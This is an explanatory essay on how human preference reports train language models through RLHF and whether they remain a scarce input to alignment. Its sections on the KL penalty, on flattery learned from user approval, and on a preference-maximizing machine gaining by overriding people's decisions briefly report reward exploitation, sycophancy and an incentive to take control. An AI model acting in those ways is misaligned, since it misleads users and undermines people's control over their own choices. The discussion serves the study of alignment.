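# Human preference reports as a scarce input to AI alignment

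## How human reports become a training target

A preference report is a person's own statement or choice indicating which of several options they want or like most. AI companies collect these reports, mostly from people they pay, and use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since 2017, preference reports have been among the main inputs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AI models now match or beat most people at judging code, proofs and arguments, so developers need fewer human verdicts on them. A person's account of what they want may be harder to replace, but how much that matters depends on how training uses it.

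Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of documents from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Reinforcement learning can narrow the gap. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In chess, the rules determine the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how helpful an answer is. People can often recognize a helpful answer when they see one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on their choices between answers.

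Before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives InstructGPT's three stages as the standard pipeline: train the model on example answers, train a reward model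 on human comparisons, then train the first model to score well on the reward model.

### One comparison, step by step

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asks two commercial models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhymed couplets, while the other is looser and plays on the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory. Developers most need a person's preference in cases like this, where neither response is correct or incorrect.

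Suppose an annotator, a person paid to compare AI outputs, reads both answers and picks the looser one. The annotator may use a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some developers have used an eight-point scale with no tie, so the annotator must favor one answer. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The record then contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reasons. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that accompanies the course, that the preferred answer may not be good, only better than the alternative on the screen.

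Ouyang and colleagues sped up the collection of comparisons by having each annotator rank four to nine answers at once, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per ranking. About 40 contractors worked on the project, and the comparison dataset covered roughly 33,000 prompts.

These records train the reward model. It is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. Write r_A for the score of answer A and r_B for the score of answer B. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choice:

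P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that A would win about 73 comparisons out of 100, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of two means 88%, and a gap of three means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. A one-point gap in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

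Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each recorded pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. Say the model scored the rhymed poem one point above the looser one, but the annotator chose the looser one. The model gave that choice only a 27% chance, so the penalty is 1.31. Had the annotator chosen the rhymed poem, the penalty would have been 0.31. In either case, training then adjusts the two scores to make the observed choice more probable, and the adjustment is nearly three times as strong when the annotator chose the looser poem. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best fit the choices as a whole.

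Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. A score therefore doesn't indicate whether both poems were bad. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

In the last stage the language model writes new goldfish poems, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scored well. No person reads these poems. For InstructGPT this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. What the model maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

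r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kind of text that annotators compared. On very different text, a high score may be unreliable, and without the penalty, training can push the model toward producing such text.

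For the same reason, developers go back to collect more comparisons. Lambert writes that the field prefers "on-policy" data, meaning comparisons between answers from the current family of models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production systems in which teams keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. Some developers drop the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, for example, fits the language model directly to the comparisons. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses it alongside the two-stage method.

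To test how well a reward model stands in for annotators, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators in the fifth group, against 72.4% for those in the training groups. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On this evidence, the reward models predicted a new annotator's choice almost as well as another annotator's choice would have. That is impressive, though the annotators' agreement with one another is a fairly low standard to match.

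### What the method assumes

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind this process. They are that each person has a preference between the two answers, that the annotation task captures it, and that pooling the choices of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal because the errors average out. For the goldfish poems, that means the annotator did like one of them better, the click recorded that preference rather than haste or the order on the screen, and a few hundred more annotators would have brought the score closer to the true signal. Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, held their views before anyone asked, and use an interface that does not distort the answer. Survey research gives reason to doubt that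 these conditions usually hold.

The formula assigns each answer a single score, so gaps between scores add up. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, then A scores two points above C, which under the formula means people prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The percentage is also ambiguous. If 100 annotators split 73 to 27 between answers A and B, everyone might lean mildly towards A and choose it about 73 times in 100, or 73 people might always prefer A and 27 always prefer B. The reward model learns the same gap of 1 in both cases, and the language model then learns to write A's kind of answer for everybody. Averaging removes noise in the first case, but in the second it overrides the consistent preference of 27 people who did not know they were voting.

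Christiano and colleagues built one kind of error into the formula. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference. This adjustment lowers the predicted chance for a gap of 1 from 73% to 71% and caps the chance at 95%, no matter how large the gap. It accounts for careless clicks, but not for a person who had no preference or who answered a different question from the one the developers meant.

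### What annotators supply

Developers use the phrase "preference data" for different kinds of human report. One is the quality judgment, which can be right or wrong regardless of what the annotator likes. For example, if a user asks for an answer in two paragraphs or less, the annotator marks whether the answer complied. InstructGPT's annotators recorded whether each output followed constraints like this one and whether it contained made-up facts.

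An annotator who picks the looser of two poems about goldfish because they like it more is giving a preference report. The annotator can be careless or insincere, but a better-informed judge could not correct the choice, because there is no answer key.

An experience report is a person's statement of how something feels or felt to them. For example, someone who has just failed an exam asks a chatbot for advice and says afterwards that the reply made them feel talked down to. That report doesn't compare two answers, so it doesn't fit the standard record of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A thumbs-down might partly reflect the feeling, but it doesn't separate it from other reasons for pressing the button.

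The comparison format does not separate judgments of quality from matters of taste. If an annotator rejects an answer because it contains a false date, the dataset records that choice the same way it records a preference for one poem over another. According to Lambert, a reward model's single score then reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

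It is also unclear whose preference a comparison records. The InstructGPT annotators mostly compared answers to other people's prompts, and their instructions told them to infer what the user wanted. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. An annotator choosing between two such lists is guessing what a stranger would find useful, which is closer to a judgment about another person than to a report of the annotator's own wishes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can guess wrong. They describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to "human values" in general.

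### Rewards without a human comparison

Developers now have two other sources of reward. One is an automatically checked reward, usually called a verifiable reward, in which a program scores the output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost and has fewer exploitable flaws than a learned reward model. A goldfish poem can be partly checkable. Lambert gives the example of a request that every sentence start with the letter g, which a few lines of code can verify, although they can't determine whether the poem is good.

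The other source is AI feedback, in which a model compares or grades responses in a person's place, often guided by written principles. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes one form, a list of weighted criteria for a good response, each specific enough for an automated judge to apply on its own. People may still write the principles or check the criteria, but they no longer choose between responses.

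### Where human comparisons remain

Recent technical reports show developers dividing training according to what a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final training stage that omits RLHF because every training prompt has a programmatic test of correctness. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a final stage that uses task-specific checkers for verifiable tasks and, for the rest, a reward model trained on curated preference pairs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model whose training ends with RLHF, after checkable tasks and software engineering, to improve the quality of interaction.

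The RLHF stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes another model in the same family, uses human choices from two sources. One is HelpSteer3, which Lambert counts among the largest recent releases of human preference data. The other is votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The model's developers also added synthetic safety data.

In other training recipes, human judgments enter at an earlier stage. To produce example conversations for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had one model write several candidate replies to a simulated user and a reward model pick the best. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a stage that its developers call RLHF but that used no new human labels. They used an existing open reward model and trained on the prompts from a well-known dataset of human comparisons, but not on its recorded choices. Any human choices behind the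 rewards were made earlier, for somebody else's project. Preference reports can evidently keep shaping models long after they are collected, so their use in a recipe doesn't show that anyone is still collecting them.

The large closed laboratories still ask people for their preferences, at least to some extent. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and it repeated the statement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that chats may enter training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) both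 list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

These disclosures establish that human comparisons are still used, but they provide very little information about how much those comparisons count. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The two companies also do not describe in these documents what their annotators compared, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the choices were matters of taste and how many were judgments of whether an answer was correct.

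## Why preference reports might be the last human input AI needs

If developers could sort their comparison data into judgments of correctness and matters of taste, they could leave correctness to machines and keep asking people about taste. Some people expect training to end up there. Their reasoning, the scarcity argument for short, has three premises:

- AI can replace human judgment wherever there is a fact to get right.
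- What a person wants depends on that person.
- Nothing else can stand in for the person, so someone still has to ask them.

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from August 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen said that "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". He said it can't decide which flavor you like either, and that a choice made by anything else would be worthless because it wouldn't be your own preference. Branwen thought AI might soon do much of his other work, so he had changed his working habits and was trying to write down preferences, desires and judgments that existed nowhere in text.

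Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reached a related view by working on how to keep machines under control. *Human Compatible* (2019), as Quanta Magazine summarizes it, proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to consult people, as a small game shows. A robot, Robbie, can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will stop a booking she would regret and allow one she would like. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the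 room is worth 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18 on average.

The extra 8 points come from something Harriet knows and Robbie doesn't. If Robbie could already predict her answer, it would gain nothing by asking. Russell and his collaborators proved more generally that the machine prefers to let the person decide unless it is completely certain what the person would do, so by their account the case for asking weakens as machines get better at prediction. Branwen's remark about ice cream doesn't include an exception for machines that can already predict the answer. Russell's principle also counts more sources of information than the scarcity argument does, because it includes behavior such as purchases and driving habits as well as answers to questions.

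### Taste as a skill and taste as a liking

When people say that AI will take over everything except taste, they can mean either skill at judging what will succeed or personal preference. Branwen described both in the same interview. He imagined a company of AIs with a Steve Jobs figure at the top who reviews every proposal and rejects the bad ones, and he suggested that such companies would outcompete those run entirely by AI. That prediction depends on the executive's skill, so the executive would no longer be needed for the job if an AI picked proposals that led to better products. When the interviewer asked what Branwen himself would still be doing at the very end, he described AIs bringing him essays while he picked the one he liked, a preference that no sales figure could prove wrong.

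AI already beats experts at one kind of taste that is a skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight new machine-learning problems that were kept unpublished. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. This separated the choice of experiments from programming ability. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding model under the same limit, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

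They then compared how much computing the models and the human experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as those attempts. An average Claude run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including wages.

The problems came with a clean numerical score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones. These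 are limits on the models' current skill, and they give no reason to think that choosing a good experiment is a matter of preference.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals and tested whether models favored the same ones. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. But the researchers' scores behaved like judgments of quality, so this gap doesn't show that people keep an edge in matters of preference. The researchers' agreement with each other rose from 53% to 68% once they had talked through their differences and only the choices made with strong confidence were counted. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. There may well be a right answer about which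 proposal is better, but nobody knows it yet because nobody has carried out the research.

Models can learn this sort of judgment from records of past decisions. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) shows this using journals' decisions.

*TasteVal* leaves out a part of research taste that is harder to classify, which is picking problems worth solving. That choice depends partly on facts, such as whether a line of work will lead to a treatment, and partly on what people care about. A better forecast won't settle, for example, whether a rare fatal disease should come before a common mild one.

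The scarcity argument therefore has to rest on what people like. Even about that, people can be mistaken in a sense. Someone who orders pistachio ice cream may find that they can't stand it, and a system with records of a million other eaters might have predicted this. What the person wants now can differ from what they will enjoy later, and the system may be better than they are at predicting the second. But the evidence that the order was a mistake still comes from the person who ate the ice cream.

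*The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste*, a forum post by a machine-learning researcher in food science, makes this point about literal taste. The standard instrument for texture compresses a sample twice and measures how hard it pushes back. Engineers use the two peaks in force to calculate springiness, chewiness and other properties, but in the researcher's experience only hardness corresponds to anything eaters notice. Machines can approximate about three of the hundreds of ways people describe enjoying food. The researcher recommends giving people the food and asking them about it. This is one practitioner's account of current instruments and doesn't show that better ones are impossible, but it describes a field where a report is still the cheapest measurement available.

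### Could an AI find out without asking?

The easiest premise to doubt is that nothing can replace a person's own report. An AI could instead watch what people do, examine their brains or read what they have already written.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell began developing in 1998, is a technical approach to learning from behavior. A system observes someone's actions and infers what reward they are pursuing. But people make mistakes, so the system has to infer their goals and their errors together. A chess player who loses a queen probably did not want to lose it, and a system that treats every action as intended will learn the wrong goal.

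In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior can't separate the reward from the planner, because many different pairs of the two produce the same behavior.

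Take a person who always picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. At least three accounts fit:

| Reward | Planner | Choice | What would help this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate 1, vanilla 0 | Picks the highest reward | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Chocolate −1, vanilla 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Chocolate | Vanilla |
| Both 0 | Picks chocolate whatever the reward | Chocolate | Either |

The person in the middle row hates chocolate and is perfectly bad at getting what they want. More observation won't expose them. A perfect maximizer of R and a perfect minimizer of −R do the same thing in every situation, because the action with the lowest value of −R is the action with the highest value of R. The trick works for imperfect planners too. Write −p for the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

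(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

For every account of what someone wants, there is an account on which they want the reverse and behave identically.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify throwing out the middle row, though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In any reasonable programming language, adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. Accounts like the bottom row, where the person has no goal and merely does what they do, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with reasons but no proof, that a realistic account is long. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay, and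 why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a system that looks for the simplest explanation will tend to pass over the true one.

People nevertheless regularly work out what their friends want, and they often agree with one another about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it.

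In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest an assumption that a machine could use, which is that people make reasonable use of limited time and brainpower. A system with this assumption would reject the hypothesis that a person is perfectly minimizing their own reward, and it would give more weight to a considered decision than to a hasty one. This looks workable, but the designers must still supply the assumption about people, as Armstrong and Mindermann said they would have to.

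Asking people does not fully avoid the problem. Saying "I'd like chocolate" is also behavior, and the perfect minimizer would say it too, to get the ice cream they hate. RLHF has the same ambiguity. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry formula assume that a higher score makes an answer more likely to win. If they reversed the formula, so that lower scores were more likely to win, and also reversed the sign of every score, the model would fit every recorded comparison exactly as well as before. They rule out the reversed version because they assume that annotators choose what they like. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can't settle the matter by describing their own goals and errors either, because such self-assessments vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

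Preference reports add detail that behavior leaves out. A purchase record shows that somebody bought chocolate ice cream. The buyer can say that it was for their daughter, that they wanted vanilla but the shop had run out, or that they have regretted it every time. If we assume that people mostly mean what they say, as nearly everyone already does, one sentence from the buyer can rule out explanations that years of receipts would leave open. Reports therefore usually reveal preferences more clearly and with less data than behavior alone, though this doesn't make them the only source.

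Brain data could in principle reveal more about preferences than behavior does. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She might want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she might be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which goal she has by seeing whether she judged Bob's hand from the cards or from his behavior.

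That works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the cards. Brain activity isn't labeled the way a program's variables are. To establish that a particular signal is a desire, researchers have to compare it with other evidence, and the obvious candidates are what people say and do. If so, researchers would still need reports to calibrate brain measurements, though perhaps far fewer reports, from fewer people.

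The remaining source is existing text, and Branwen's own view of it limits the scarcity argument. He thinks that a future AI could recover a person's stable, long-term characteristics from their writing, but not things the person might ordinarily forget, such as how they felt at a particular time or what they thought of some film. The AI could presumably infer a lifelong preference for chocolate, but not last Tuesday's craving for pistachio unless someone wrote it down. Much of the existing text consists of old preference reports, so an AI that relies on it is still using human input, though without collecting any more.

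### Predicting a choice and having the authority to make it

If an AI could predict every choice a person would make, the person would no longer have any information that the AI lacked, and Branwen's claim would need a different defense. An election suggests one. A pollster who could predict every ballot perfectly would still have no right to cast them, because votes decide who governs as well as informing the authorities of what voters want.

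Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special standing people have when they speak about their own minds. In 1984, Donald Davidson described it as a presumption that someone who sincerely says what they want or believe is not mistaken. Listeners grant no such presumption when the speaker describes somebody else's mind. The presumption can be wrong, since people sometimes deceive themselves about what they want, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever contradicts them.

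Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), adds that people often answer a question about their own attitudes by making up their minds, without looking for evidence about themselves. A diner who hears "What do you want?" usually looks at the menu and decides, without reviewing their past orders. A friend may forecast the decision correctly, but the forecast is a belief about the diner, whereas the diner's answer is a commitment. If the diner changes their mind, the forecast turns out to be wrong, but the earlier answer is only out of date.

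Neither philosopher's point shows by itself that people have a right to get what they choose. That requires the further moral claim that people should control their own lives, at least where the consequences fall mainly on them. Without such a claim, an AI designed to satisfy preferences has an incentive to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that if a person is less than fully rational, a machine that maximizes the person's inferred reward does better by overriding their decisions. They note that their mathematics cannot yet express self-determination. A designer who wants people to keep making their own choices must therefore build that in separately, however accurately the machine has learned what they like.

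This defense of the scarcity argument holds even if AI can predict preferences perfectly, but it applies to much less of the data developers collect. People have first-person authority only over their own wants. The InstructGPT annotators were mostly guessing what strangers would find useful, so a more accurate machine could replace their guesses without taking a decision away from anyone. People can also delegate decisions. Someone who tells a friend to order for them exercises their authority once and avoids a dozen questions. An AI that respected people's authority might need to get a standing instruction, let them object and ask them directly when the stakes are high, but it would not obviously need tens of thousands of comparisons between chatbot answers.

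### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with preferences. A preference records only that one option ranks above another, not the reasons and values from which people construct that ranking when they choose. An annotator might pick the looser of two goldfish poems because the joke was good or because rhymed couplets annoy them. The record is the same either way, but the reason determines what this annotator would want from a poem for a funeral. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as the standard of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated.

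In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that researchers came to use preferences without defending the choice. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. They drew the sample from papers citing four well-known works, including those by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, so it probably overrepresents research that starts from human comparisons. They also worry that as AI models replace human annotators, people could lose ways to contest the values built into these systems.

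This criticism mostly changes the kind of human input that alignment needs, rather than removing the need. People have to negotiate a standard themselves. An AI might predict the agreement they would reach, but the prediction would not bind anyone, just as predicting a vote does not elect anyone. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, the last human input would consist largely of reasons, objections and consent, none of which appear in the usual comparison record.

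Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to preferences on different grounds, arguing that people often want bad things. Users reward agreement more reliably than correction, and annotators who lack expertise mistake fluency and confidence for quality, so a model that learns from approval learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would train AI for competence, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that user preferences can't override. They would grade a business plan by whether the business survives and medical advice by what happens to the patient.

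Much of this agrees with the scarcity argument, which also holds that human raters shouldn't settle questions of fact. But choosing what to measure still depends on preferences. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that advice about education could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They let the user's goal decide, and they treat disputes over the goal as legitimate trade-offs between values. They also defend their limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This too is a claim about human preferences, though considered ones rather than the quick reactions a thumbs button records. Their argument is a good reason for developers to ask people about goals rather than whether an answer sounded right.

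### Options that have no ranking

A person can understand and care about a choice and still have no preference to report. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He had a good idea of what would follow from each option, but found neither better. Philosophers test whether such options are equal by imagining a slight improvement to one, such as letting the student contribute a little more to the war effort. If the options were equal, he would then prefer the improved one. He still has no preference, so the options are incomparable.

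A reward model can't represent this. It gives each answer a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Wang makes the equivalent point about AI agents that use a weighted sum of several objectives, like a self-driving car that trades safety against comfort. Such an agent always finds a winner or a tie. The alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but that list mixes incomparable options with equal ones, and with pairs where anyone would immediately see which is better. Wang does not extend this argument directly to language models, which can at least write that a choice is hard.

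Some of the choices recorded in preference data are therefore arbitrary picks. A button for ties would not help, because a tie means that the options are equal. An interface could run the test itself by improving one answer slightly and asking again, but this would add a question each time. In most cases it would hardly be worth the trouble. Wang gives the everyday example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, where tossing a coin seems appropriate.

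High-stakes choices between incomparable options are some of the best support for the scarcity argument. Sartre's student had no existing preference that a machine could have inferred from his behavior, brain or letters. He had to form one by deliberating. Wang thinks that a machine in his position could pick at random but could resolve the choice only by changing its own objectives, and doubts that giving machines that much autonomy is clearly desirable.

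Wang also describes a public decision with the same structure. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded the deaths, regional inequality and transport distances each would produce. They could discard any rule that another beat on every measure. They left policymakers to choose among the rest, where saving more lives meant less equal access. A better simulation would have made the figures more accurate, but policymakers would still have had to make that choice.

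### Options that people can't understand

Asking also fails if the person can't understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI, as far above people as people are above ants, would have options that do not fit human concepts. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and must do what the ants want, in the ants' own terms. In one story, a fungus strikes the colonies, and the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. They steer infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another story, humans who are free to take any action do no better for the ants. These humans find satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the nests.

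People can judge some results without understanding the methods behind them. A patient who knows no chemistry can report that the pain has stopped, and an ant might in some sense prefer a living colony to a dead one, which would be enough to judge the antifungal. But ants can't judge results that are themselves beyond their understanding. In a later story, a human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and it decides that some ants should travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light. The council can't ask the ants, and its members disagree about how to interpret what little the ants communicate. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

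Fewer questions might also depend on human preferences than the scarcity argument implies. If moral realism is true, there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Some questions that look like matters of preference would then be questions of fact, and a superintelligent AI would probably answer them better than people could. Conitzer leaves open whether moral realism is true. Even if it is, the moral facts seem unlikely to include personal tastes, such as which ice cream someone likes.

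The scarcity argument fits best with a different future that Conitzer considers, in which an AI surpasses people in every intellectual respect but has no access to what it is like to be one. It would resemble the scientist in a thought experiment who knows everything about the physics of color but has always lived in a black-and-white room. People could then tell the AI something it could not work out from physics or neuroscience, and alignment would have to be built around conveying it. Conitzer presents this as one of several possibilities, and adds that people might be able to supply enough of this information at the start, in which case the AI would not need more later.

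## How reliable preference reports are

RLHF and the scarcity argument both depend on people actually preferring what they say they prefer. But an annotator who picks the looser of two goldfish poems today might pick the rhymed one next week, or if the question were worded differently. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this instability since the 1960s, and AI researchers have recently begun looking for it in training data.

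### Answers with no settled preference behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of unstable survey answers in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people's answers changed from one interview to the next. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they would have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random.

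A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. The annotation scales described earlier don't have one, and calling a tie still expresses an opinion. Christopher Achen, one of the critics of Converse's reading, argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions change their answers, in which case the survey is at fault.

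People can also care about a choice and still not have a ranking ready. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may rank the same two options in opposite orders, depending on how they have to answer. Take a pair of bets like the ones they used:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

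Suppose a safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot. When people choose between bets like these, many take the safe one, but many of the same people ask a higher selling price for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone setting a price starts from the size of the prize and adjusts too little for the odds, while a direct choice draws attention to the odds.

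Suppose someone prefers the safe bet in a direct choice but values it at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. If they started with the long shot and acted on all these answers, they would trade it for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for $3.80, and pay $5 to get the long shot back, leaving them $1.20 poorer. No fixed ranking of the two bets could produce all these answers.

Slovic later described preferences like these as constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator asked which poem is better written may think about rhyme, while one asked which they enjoyed more may think about the joke. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks answer A in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. Training on such choices becomes a problem when they depend on something the model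 shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question or which answer came first.

Annotators of chatbot answers show a milder version of the same effect. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Across 720 pairs, the students' scores agreed with their own choices only 60% of the time. Most mismatches came from a tie in one of the two formats, so switching formats often made a preference appear or disappear. It reversed the preference in only about 12% of cases.

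Annotators with firm preferences can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One might think a "helpful" answer is informative, another that it is emotionally supportive, and a third that it suggests something to do. If a user has just failed an exam, one annotator might pick the reply with a study plan and another the sympathetic one, even though both might want the same reply if they had failed an exam themselves. Developers who mistake this for a difference in taste might build a personalized model when they should have rewritten the instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewording the guidelines cut annotators' agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

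### What a repeated question can detect

The simplest check is to give annotators the same comparison again later. It works well for non-attitudes, since someone answering at random will contradict themselves about half the time when there are two options. Other problems can pass the test easily:

| Problem | Result of repeating the question | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator has no opinion | Answers often change | None needed |
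| The wording shaped the preference | Answers may match, because the wording is the same | Reword the question |
| The annotator tends to click the first answer | Answers match | Reverse the order |
| The annotator reads "helpful" in an unusual way | Answers match | Ask what they took it to mean |

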